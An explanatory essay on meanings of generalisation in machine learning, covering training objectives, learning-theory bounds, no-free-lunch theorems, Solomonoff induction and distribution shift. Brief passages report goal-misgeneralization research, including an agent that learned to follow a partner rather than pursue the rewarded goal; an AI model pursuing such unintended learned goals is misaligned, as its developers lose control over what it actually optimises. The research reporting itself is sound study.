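# What "generalisation" means for AI systems, within and outside the training objective

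## What a training objective covers and what lies outside it

Generalisation in machine learning means applying what a system learned from its training data to cases that the data did not contain. A spam filter that recognised only the exact messages in its training set would be of little use, so nearly everyone who builds learning systems wants them to generalise, but they do not all want the same kind of generalisation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing, covering 619 experiments, and found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like or which kinds matter most. The term is still unsettled. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as consistency when the same input is worded differently, a standard that a model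 could meet by giving the same wrong answer every time.

Phrases like "beyond training" can refer to several different things. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post from the company Goodfire AI, opens by saying that a model that acts smart on its training data will usually keep doing so "outside of its training data". That phrase covers both a new question of a familiar kind and a question in a format that no developer ever used. In a different sense, it arguably also covers a habit of flattering the user in a model whose grader checked only the arithmetic. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions.

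### Scoring rules, distributions and objectives

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts the number of parameters in modern generative models at between a billion and a trillion. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function do well at some task.

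Supervised learning is the simplest case. Developers collect inputs paired with correct answers, say photographs of skin with a diagnosis for each. The pairs they hold are the training sample. The training distribution is the source of those pairs, expressed as probabilities: how often each kind of photograph, with each diagnosis, would turn up if the collecting went on for ever. A scoring rule grades one output at a time. It might be the squared difference between the model's number and the correct one, or simply 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. (Researchers call it a loss when low is good and a reward when high is good.) The training objective is the average of the scoring rule over the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as

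$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

where $f$ is the model, $P$ the training distribution, $\ell$ the scoring rule and $\mathbb{E}$ an average.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because nobody has all of $P$. Training instead lowers the average over the sample, usually by gradient descent, which estimates how the score would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves them all a little in the better direction, and repeats. Developers then test the model on pairs they randomly set aside beforehand. According to D'Amour and colleagues, a good result supports a promise about aggregate performance on further data from $P$, but not about any single case or about data from anywhere else.

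Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start from the same recipe, except that the text supplies its own answers. The input is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. The scoring rule is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's notation the objective is

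$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ for the unknown source of the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has nearly the same formula, but there the average runs over the training corpus itself. This looks like a quibble about notation, and it is really the difference between a sample and a distribution. A corpus is a finite pile of documents, which anyone who holds it can search. The distribution behind it is an idealisation, and for text from all over the web it is not obvious what that distribution would be.

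Reinforcement learning drops the correct answer and keeps the grade. The model attempts a task, the scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For language models, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, use the objective

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{train}},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

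in which $D_{\text{train}}$ is a distribution of tasks, $\pi$ is the model and $R$ is the reward. The tasks come from the developers but the attempts $y$ come from the model, so an attempt that the model never makes never earns a grade, good or bad. The reward may come from a second model, itself a product of training on human preferences, or from an ordinary program. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose a program. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in their reinforcement learning data allowed an unambiguous automatic check, so they could avoid the noise of a learned grader.

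*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes learning as choosing a function from inputs to outputs, based on how well each function scores on the training data. In reinforcement learning, the inputs are situations, or histories of observations, and the outputs are actions.

### Three boundaries

A case can lie outside the training examples, the training distribution, or what the training objective determines. If a model is trained on photographs from a set of clinics, a new photograph from the same clinics and cameras is outside only the examples, while one from a hospital with different cameras and patients is also outside the distribution.

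The boundary of the objective is different in kind because it divides behaviour as well as inputs. Behaviour is undetermined if it could vary without changing the value of the training objective. This can happen in two ways.

One is that the input has no probability in training, or next to none, so that the model's response to it adds nothing to the average. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a toy language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equal run of b's. The string "aabb" belongs to it. No string in the language begins "abaa". A model trained on the language will still produce some continuation if a user types "abaa", and no continuation makes its score better or worse. (Reizinger and colleagues turn this into a formal result about how far equally good language models can differ.)

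A property can also lie outside the objective because the scoring rule ignores it, even on ordinary training inputs. In a small demonstration, Barzdukas and colleagues first trained a language model to open about half its answers with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob". As Alice, it answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt carried the label A and refused if it carried the label B. As Bob, it did the opposite. They then ran reinforcement learning on label-A prompts alone, rewarding only the correct letter. An answer that opened with "I am Bob" and gave the correct letter would have scored just as well, yet the model ended up answering as Alice nearly every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

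Training can substantially change a property that the objective doesn't grade if, in that particular model, the property is linked to something that earns reward. The property is still undetermined by the objective, because the objective doesn't require that result.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A very small example shows the boundary of the objective with nothing else in the way. Suppose that every training input $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is always $y = x$. Consider two rules that a model might end up with:

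- Rule A: $y = x$ everywhere.
- Rule B: $y = x$ up to 1, and $y = 1$ for anything larger.

Rules A and B both have zero error on the training sample and on any test sample from the same source. At $x = 3$, however, rule A gives 3 and rule B gives 1. No amount of data from the original range would distinguish them, because they always agree there.

The data also don't determine which rule is correct, because the same data could describe different situations. If $x$ is the true length of a plank and $y$ is a tape measure's reading, rule A is the sensible one. If $x$ is the weight on a kitchen scale that tops out at one kilogram, rule B is right. Which rule a learner arrives at depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit equally well. Fitting a straight line yields rule A. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the closest training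 example, gives something very near 1 at $x = 3$ and so behaves like rule B. A neural network's inductive bias is harder to identify, and Shah and colleagues add that chance also plays a part, for instance through the parameters' random starting values.

If the input 3 now appears in training with the answer 3, but only once in a trillion draws, rule A technically scores better on the objective than rule B. Under squared error, rule B's loss on that one draw is $(3-1)^2 = 4$, which adds 0.000000000004 to its average loss. That difference is too small to affect any real training run, so a negligible probability should be treated like a probability of zero.

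The input distribution can change without going outside what the objective covers. If the training inputs cluster near 0 and the later ones cluster near 1, the distribution has changed, but rules A and B both stay correct. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of models that write programs, distinguishes shifts like this, within the range of training inputs, from extrapolation to inputs wholly outside it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) claims more broadly that the usual objective by definition underspecifies performance on a different distribution, since training measures error only on its own distribution. That is too strong for the clustered inputs, at least if the model fits perfectly. It is closer to the truth for real models, which always have some remaining error and may have most of it in a region that training rarely sampled.

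D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial version of the two rules, from epidemiology. They simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ that a person stays infectious, and estimated both from the number of infections in the early weeks. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and only that rate can be estimated from the data. For example, $\beta = 1.25$ per day with $D = 1$ day and $\beta = 0.35$ per day with $D = 10$ days both give growth of 0.25 per day. But if the epidemic starts from a handful of cases, the model predicts that about 2% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 36% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that settings that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of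 magnitude apart, and that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

The same example contains an ungraded property, the number of people who have recovered, because the scoring rule measures only the squared error on infections. Infected people recover ten times as fast with $D = 1$ as with $D = 10$, so even in the early weeks the two settings imply recovery counts that differ by a factor of ten. A count of recoveries would have distinguished the two settings immediately. D'Amour and colleagues note that recoveries are usually not observed, and that epidemiologists who advise governments narrow the possibilities with outside evidence, such as how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

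### What a scoring rule can grade and what training graded

The scoring rule often applies unchanged to cases outside the training examples. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner bot always took the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too, and its reward fell further and further below zero.

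The reward rule stayed the same and graded the new situation correctly, and the agent's observations included the falling reward. But the situation had contributed nothing to the training average, so a policy of "follow the partner" had scored as well as a policy of "find the correct order". People arguing about generalisation often confuse whether a rule can grade a case with whether training did grade cases like it.

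Scoring rules also differ in whether they need a known correct answer. Squared error can grade an answer at $x = 3$ only after someone has supplied the correct one. A program that tests code against a specification or checks a proof line by line doesn't need one, so it can grade a solution to a problem that nobody has solved before.

### A boundary for each stage

Developers train language models on several objectives. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe training as a series of stages, each a separate optimisation with its own loss and dataset. In their account, the stages are typically pre-training on a huge general corpus, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the behaviour the developers want, and then reinforcement learning.

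The details of training vary between models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes the training of a model with about 375 billion parameters. Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material. Mid-training kept the next-token scoring rule but used different data, about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and weighted towards long documents, reasoning, coding and records of AI agents at work. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five versions of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when to abstain). An automatic verifier scored the outcome in each domain. The team merged the five versions into one model, then used supervised fine-tuning to address gaps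 found in testing.

Each training stage has its own data distribution and scoring rule, so what lies outside training differs by stage. Suppose a model's reinforcement learning consisted entirely of mathematics with checkable answers. A request for a lullaby is far outside the distribution of those tasks but well within that of the pre-training text. If the model writes a good lullaby, it may only have kept an ability from pre-training rather than generalised from mathematics. Hupkes and colleagues account for this in their classification of experiments, which records the stages between which the data change, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, or fine-tuning and the final test.

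### Five meanings of the word

Researchers attach five main meanings to "generalisation".

In statistical learning theory, a model generalises if its average error on new draws from the training distribution is close to its error on the training sample. The difference between the two errors is called the generalisation gap. Researchers who study distribution shift require accuracy on data from a different distribution. Others say a model generalises if it has learned the rule behind its data and applies it to inputs unlike any in training. Some use the word for learning itself, and for how little experience a system needs before it can do a new task. In AI safety, it often refers to what a model does, including which goals it pursues, in situations where the training objective does not determine its behaviour.

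## Generalisation as accuracy on new samples from the same distribution

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a model's performance on a sample is a reliable guide to its performance on the source of that sample. Its standard of generalisation covers only new draws from the training distribution. This restriction allows theorems that apply to spam, skin photographs and speech alike, because they depend on the number of examples and the flexibility of the learner rather than on details of the domain.

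### From one classifier to a thousand

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use the example of a shopper who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it will be good. Any rule that answers "good" or "bad" for every combination of the two is a classifier. If the scoring rule is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the training objective is simply the probability of a mistake on a new mango. Statisticians call this the true risk of the classifier $h$:

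$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[h(x) \neq y]$$

The shopper can compute only the empirical error $R_S(h)$, the share of the $m$ mangoes in the sample $S$ that $h$ gets wrong. The generalisation gap is $|R_P(h) - R_S(h)|$.

The theory's only assumption about the mangoes is that past and future ones are all drawn independently from the same distribution $P$, which can be any distribution.

Suppose first that the shopper settles on a single classifier before tasting anything. Its empirical error is then like the share of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far that share can stray from the true probability:

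$$\Pr\big[\,|R_P(h) - R_S(h)| > \epsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test examples, the chance that a model's accuracy on the test set differs from its accuracy on the whole distribution by more than 0.0136 is at most 5%. This bound applies because the developers fixed the model before they looked at the test set, which is why setting a test set aside is useful.

Accuracy on the training data can overstate accuracy on new samples, because the learner chooses its classifier after seeing the training data. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, but that person is no more likely than the others to guess the next toss correctly. Similarly, a learner that picks whichever of many classifiers best fits the training data may pick one that did well by chance.

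Uniform convergence removes this risk by requiring the gap to be small for every candidate at once. It is then small for whichever one the learner picks, however it picks. For a finite class $H$ with $|H|$ candidates, the chance that at least one of them misleads is no more than the sum of the individual chances, $2|H|e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives a bound that holds for all candidates together, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

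$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, 1,000 candidate classifiers and 10,000 examples, $2|H|/\delta$ is 40,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.023. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 classifiers have a training error within 2.3 percentage points of their true risk. A million candidates would raise this bound only to 3.0 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

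Most classes in use are infinite (there are infinitely many ways to draw a line across the mango chart), so counting candidates does not work. Capacity, which measures how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels, replaces the count. For problems with two labels, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but can never do this for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

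The field's central theorem is that a class has uniform convergence for every distribution if and only if its capacity is finite. A class with lower capacity needs fewer examples for the same guarantee.

### A small gap and a low risk

"Generalises well" can mean either that the gap is small or that the true risk is low, and writers switch between the two meanings. Sterkenburg and colleagues first describe a model that generalises as one that correctly classifies new images, and a few pages later define good generalisation as a small gap. A model can meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, a classifier for a balanced yes-or-no question that is wrong on 50% of both the training data and the test data has no gap, but it is no more accurate than random guessing.

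The theorem limits only the gap. To get a low true risk, the learner also needs a class that contains at least one good classifier, which does not depend on the class's capacity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round at 19 as on a clock. The learner has seen that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it maps 0.

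One class of candidates consists of the straight lines $a_1x + a_0$ and has 361 members. Exactly one of them, $f(x) = x$, fits the observations, and its value at 0 is 0. Another class consists of the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. It also has 361 members, and the only one that fits has the value 9 at 0. The bound is the same for both classes. Ebtekar and colleagues built the second class from the observations, which the theorem does not allow. But someone who happened to choose that class before seeing the observations would have had as good a guarantee as someone who chose the lines.

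This holds for capacity in general. If every classifier in a class reverses its answers on the same arbitrary set of inputs, the VC dimension does not change. Learning theory therefore gives a reason to use a small class, but not a reason to prefer one small class over another, and a badly chosen one will fit even the training data poorly. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that learning theory can rule out either overfitting or underfitting in advance, but not both.

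### Perfect fit without overfitting

Neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still be accurate on new samples. This is a problem for the classical view, which holds that a model flexible enough to do so has probably fitted the noise too. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the problem famous with experiments on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Without the usual measures against overfitting, an Inception-type network with about 1.65 million parameters correctly classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images.

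They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same network in the same way. It again reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten categories would give. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned over 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

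The gap was therefore about 14 points with real labels and 90 points with random ones, although the network and the training procedure were the same. A bound that depends only on what the network can represent has to cover both cases, so it must allow a gap of 90 points, which makes it useless for the real labels. Restricting the bound to functions that training can reach does not help, because these include functions that memorise random labels.

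Label noise makes the difficulty worse. If 5% of labels are unpredictable errors, even the best possible classifier has a true risk of 5%. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 0.05, however much data it is trained on, but it may predict nearly as well as the best possible classifier.

These experiments are consistent with the theorems. A guarantee that holds for every distribution requires finite capacity, but a learner can succeed without such a guarantee. The experiments do undermine the standard explanation of why learners succeed, which is that they choose from a simple class or give up some fit for simplicity.

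### Whether simplicity explains it

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep networks gave little reason to rethink generalisation. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$, which is flexible enough to fit pure noise. During fitting, the penalty on each coefficient increases steeply with the power of $x$ that it multiplies. The polynomial therefore fits a line to data that lie on a line, and uses higher powers only when the fit needs them. It can memorise noise and still predict well on structured data, as deep networks do, yet polynomials are well understood. The penalty is an example of what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions over others without excluding any.

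Wilson treats double descent the same way. This is the finding that test error often falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. Researchers had described it by 1989, and linear models show it too. Wilson argues that once a model is large enough to fit the data perfectly in many ways, adding parameters makes it easier for training to find the simpler fits.

Wilson also has a theorem. Before seeing any data, give each candidate $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

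$$R_P(h) \le R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With equal weights, this is essentially the earlier bound. Suppose instead that a classifier that takes $k$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-k}$. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a classifier that fits perfectly and takes 100 bits to describe has a true risk of at most 6%. One that has memorised 10,000 random yes-or-no labels needs around 10,000 bits, and the bound then allows a risk of 59%, which is worse than random guessing. This inequality therefore separates real labels from random ones, which capacity could not do. It can also give informative bounds for real networks. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Lotfi and colleagues showed, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify no more than 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images.

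Sterkenburg and colleagues are unconvinced by explanations of this type. They point out that in the classical theory, simplicity was a property of a class of models, and a theorem connected it to a small gap. In the newer accounts, simplicity means that an individual model has small parameters, is smooth or has a short description. They know of no comparable theorem that connects any of these properties to good prediction, and they think the newer accounts rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem. The simplicity of an individual model also depends on the description language, since a function that is short to write in one language can be long in another.

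They respond that bounds like Wilson's are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem.

Wilson's inequality still holds for individual classifiers, whether or not the world is simple. But its guarantee depends on which functions were given large weights in advance. If someone gave those weights to long, contorted functions and one of them fitted the data, it would have the same guarantee. The inequality can therefore provide a guarantee for a particular trained network once someone has compressed it, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs are compressible, which is most of what people wanted explained.

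One could answer that the world is simple, or that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the first answer too sweeping to explain much. They also discuss the more modest approach of looking for the bias that suits each domain. They cite some supporting evidence from Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of a standard type of network was close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data.

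### Hume's problem and the missing free lunch

All of these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such an assumption. The fact that the sun has risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. Arguing that the future has always resembled the past until now does not help, because that argument relies on the principle in doubt. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that assuming a fixed distribution is a substantial claim about the uniformity of nature, though they add that the puzzle about neural networks does not depend on it. A developer can check whether this month's data resemble last month's but cannot check next month's, and the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes.

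A version of Hume's problem remains even when the distribution is fixed, because the learner must still make predictions about inputs it has never seen. The no-free-lunch theorems address this problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing from the days before. Each method gets no guesses wrong in exactly one history, one wrong in three histories, two wrong in three, and all three wrong in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore wrong half the time, whether it predicts more of the same or a change.

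On the strong reading of these results, no learning method is better justified than any other. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), if two scientists choose hypotheses by different procedures, there is no *a priori* basis for preferring either hypothesis. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, applied this even to cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on held-out data. Doing so would have no more formal justification than choosing the method that does worst.

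Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading because it averages over all histories as if they were equally likely, which amounts to assuming that yesterday's oatmeal carries no information about today's. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so all methods do equally badly. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers another weighting of the histories has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform weighting needs justifying too, and that Wolpert has not justified it.

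It is still true, as a weaker claim, that any method that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others.

This is compatible with the theorems about the gap. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a learner picks the best of 1,000 classifiers using 10,000 examples. Every classifier has a true risk of about 50% and a training error within a few points of that, and the bound of 0.023 holds as usual. No theorem can guarantee a low risk without further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a chosen class of candidates, and that the mathematics justifies the algorithm relative to that choice. This seems right, and it explains how cross-validation can be better than its opposite even though no method is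 best everywhere.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot show which biases work, because learning a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies one level up. They extend the point to evolution, where selection can strengthen a bias that was there at the start but cannot create one. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18, drawn uniformly from all such functions. Each day brings one input, and only creatures with the right output survive. After three days, the survivors have been right about all three inputs. On the fourth day, if the input is new, one in nineteen of them survives, as chance would predict.

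### Universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is still an answer, which they take from a 1964 proposal by Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff's predictor forecasts a sequence of bits by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of its length, and the weight then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts.

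The scoring rule is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, which developers also use for language models. Because the average includes every program, the probability it assigns to a sequence is at least the probability any one program assigns, multiplied by that program's starting weight. So a program with weight $2^{-100}$ can beat the average by at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69, in total loss, which is about 0.00007 per prediction over a million predictions. This holds for every sequence, even if the data don't come from a fixed distribution.

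The obvious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by favouring programs that are short given all the information already available, including existing software, stored data and the web, rather than programs that are simple in themselves. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command. They prove that a rival can do much better than a predictor that favours these programs only if the rival's code already contains information about the coming data that the predictor lacks. They also prove that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to create such information.

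As a reply to Hume, this changes the question, because Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that nothing realistically available would do much better than the universal predictor, which may still be inaccurate. Their theorem is consistent with the oatmeal count, since on most sequences every available method does badly and the universal predictor does about as badly as the rest. The result also depends on its scoring rule. If the score is the number of mistakes, the universal predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequences, while either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time on those sequences.

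A more serious difficulty is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of no more than one half. The predictor's loss is then at least 0.69 at every step, yet the program that generates the sequence can predict it perfectly. Every approximation that a computer can run therefore lacks the property that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive. Sterkenburg adds that, with a suitable choice of universal computer, any prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate it then means little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

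Ebtekar and colleagues give a fair answer about the choice of computer, which is that if a better language is already available, a short program can find and use it with a small fixed overhead. Their answer on computability is weaker, and they set aside the trade-off between computing time and accuracy. Their case that real networks resemble the ideal is preliminary, as they acknowledge. They cite a result that wide networks with randomly chosen parameters disproportionately compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They leave open whether this tendency extends to short programs in general, and how it affects the training methods developers actually use.

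## Generalisation as accuracy after the distribution changes

The theorems of statistical learning assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Many researchers think a model generalises in a useful sense only if it stays accurate when the distribution changes, because in practice it nearly always does change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls such changes the norm in real use, and gives as examples medical images from different machines and hospitals, lane markings in different cities, and speech in different accents.

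During its development, one AI model matched certified ophthalmologists at grading photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. When Beede and colleagues (2020) studied the model in clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs taken there because the lighting was poor. Theorems about generalisation don't rule out this failure, because the Thai photographs came from a different source than the developers' own.

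### Three ways for the data to change

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution moves. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not, so $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. For example, suppose a model labels 95% of well-lit photographs correctly and 60% of dim ones. If 90% of the developers' photographs are well lit, its test accuracy is 91.5%. In a clinic where only 20% are well lit, its accuracy is 67%.

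In label shift, the frequency of each answer, $P(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a certain kind of spot appears in 80% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones. If 5% of patients have the disease, a patient with the spot has it with probability $0.04/(0.04+0.095)$, or about 30%, so the best guess is "healthy". If 30% have the disease, the probability rises to $0.24/(0.24+0.07)$, or about 77%, and the best guess becomes "diseased".

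In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and answers changes. In 2020, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of Covid-19. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common among infected people, so a model trained on 2020 records would misjudge later patients. A clinic can also cause sudden concept shift by lowering its threshold for referring patients, which changes the right answer for some photographs from "don't refer" to "refer".

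These categories overlap. The label-shift example also changed $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of disease given a spot. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. A clinic that knows its own disease rate can correct for label shift by arithmetic, without retraining the model. Covariate shift may require more dim photographs in the training data, and concept shift usually requires new labels.

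*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data, and that even reasonable shifts are hard to handle all at once. Anyone who uses "generalise" in this sense therefore has to say which changes they mean.

### A bound on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much accuracy a classifier can lose in moving from a source distribution $S$, which supplies labelled examples, to a target distribution $T$, which supplies few or none. For every yes-or-no classifier $h$ in a class $H$,

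$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

where $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the error rates on the source and the target. The divergence $d$ measures how differently $S$ and $T$ weight the regions where two classifiers in $H$ could disagree:

$$d(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|$$

It runs from 0 to 2. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

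To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If $h$ is wrong about a target case, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. By the definition of $d$, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. They can disagree about a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

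Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and $H$ consists of rules that answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" at or above it. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and target inputs from 0.1 to 1. Two rules disagree only on inputs between their thresholds. The interval from 0 to 0.1 contains 10% of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, and no interval has a larger difference, so half the divergence is 0.1. If the correct threshold is 0.5 for both distributions, $\lambda$ is zero, and a learner that chooses 0.53 has a source error of 3%. The bound limits its target error to 13%, while its actual target error is 3.3%.

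If the correct threshold on the target is 0.6 instead, no rule is correct on both distributions, and the best compromise has a joint error of 10%. The bound rises to 23%, and the actual target error of the learner's rule rises to 7.8%.

The bound is appealing because a developer can estimate most of it before labelling anything in the new place. The developer measures source error by ordinary testing, and estimates the divergence by training a second classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. The better this classifier does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues add a further term for the sampling error in this estimate. For the threshold rules, at 95% confidence, the term adds 19 percentage points to the bound with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place, and 2.3 points with a million from each.

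No amount of unlabelled data reveals $\lambda$, because it depends on the correct answers in the new place.

### Why there is no general guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm, however clever, can do without a small $\lambda$. A version of their main example has 2,000 points in a row, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. The correct answer is "no" for every source point and "yes" for every target point.

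Any stretch of the row contains nearly equal numbers of source and target points, so half the divergence is only 0.001. No point belongs to both distributions, so the correct answer for a given point never changes, and the example counts as covariate shift. Yet a threshold rule that gets every source point right gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong. The joint error is 0.999, and the bound comes to $0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1$, which is true but useless because an error rate can never exceed 1.

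Labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot by themselves guarantee accurate predictions on the target. Two possible worlds can share the same data of both kinds, while the correct target answers are all "yes" in one and all "no" in the other. Whatever a learner predicts for the target, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

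A small joint error is not enough either if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small joint error are enough together, as the bound shows, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing. This is a problem for much research, because covariate shift is a very common assumption. The assumption is weak because exact inputs rarely recur, and if no photograph appears in both hospitals, no pair of labels can contradict it.

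The same difficulty affects the natural remedy of giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct answer is "yes" everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, and all the target inputs lie above 0.95. The threshold that best fits the whole source is 0.85, with "yes" below it and "no" above, so the rule answers "no" to every target input. Reweighting changes those answers to "yes". This makes them all correct if the target labels are still "yes", as they were in training, but all wrong if the labels have switched to "no". Ben-David and colleagues point out that a learner without target labels cannot tell which case it is in.

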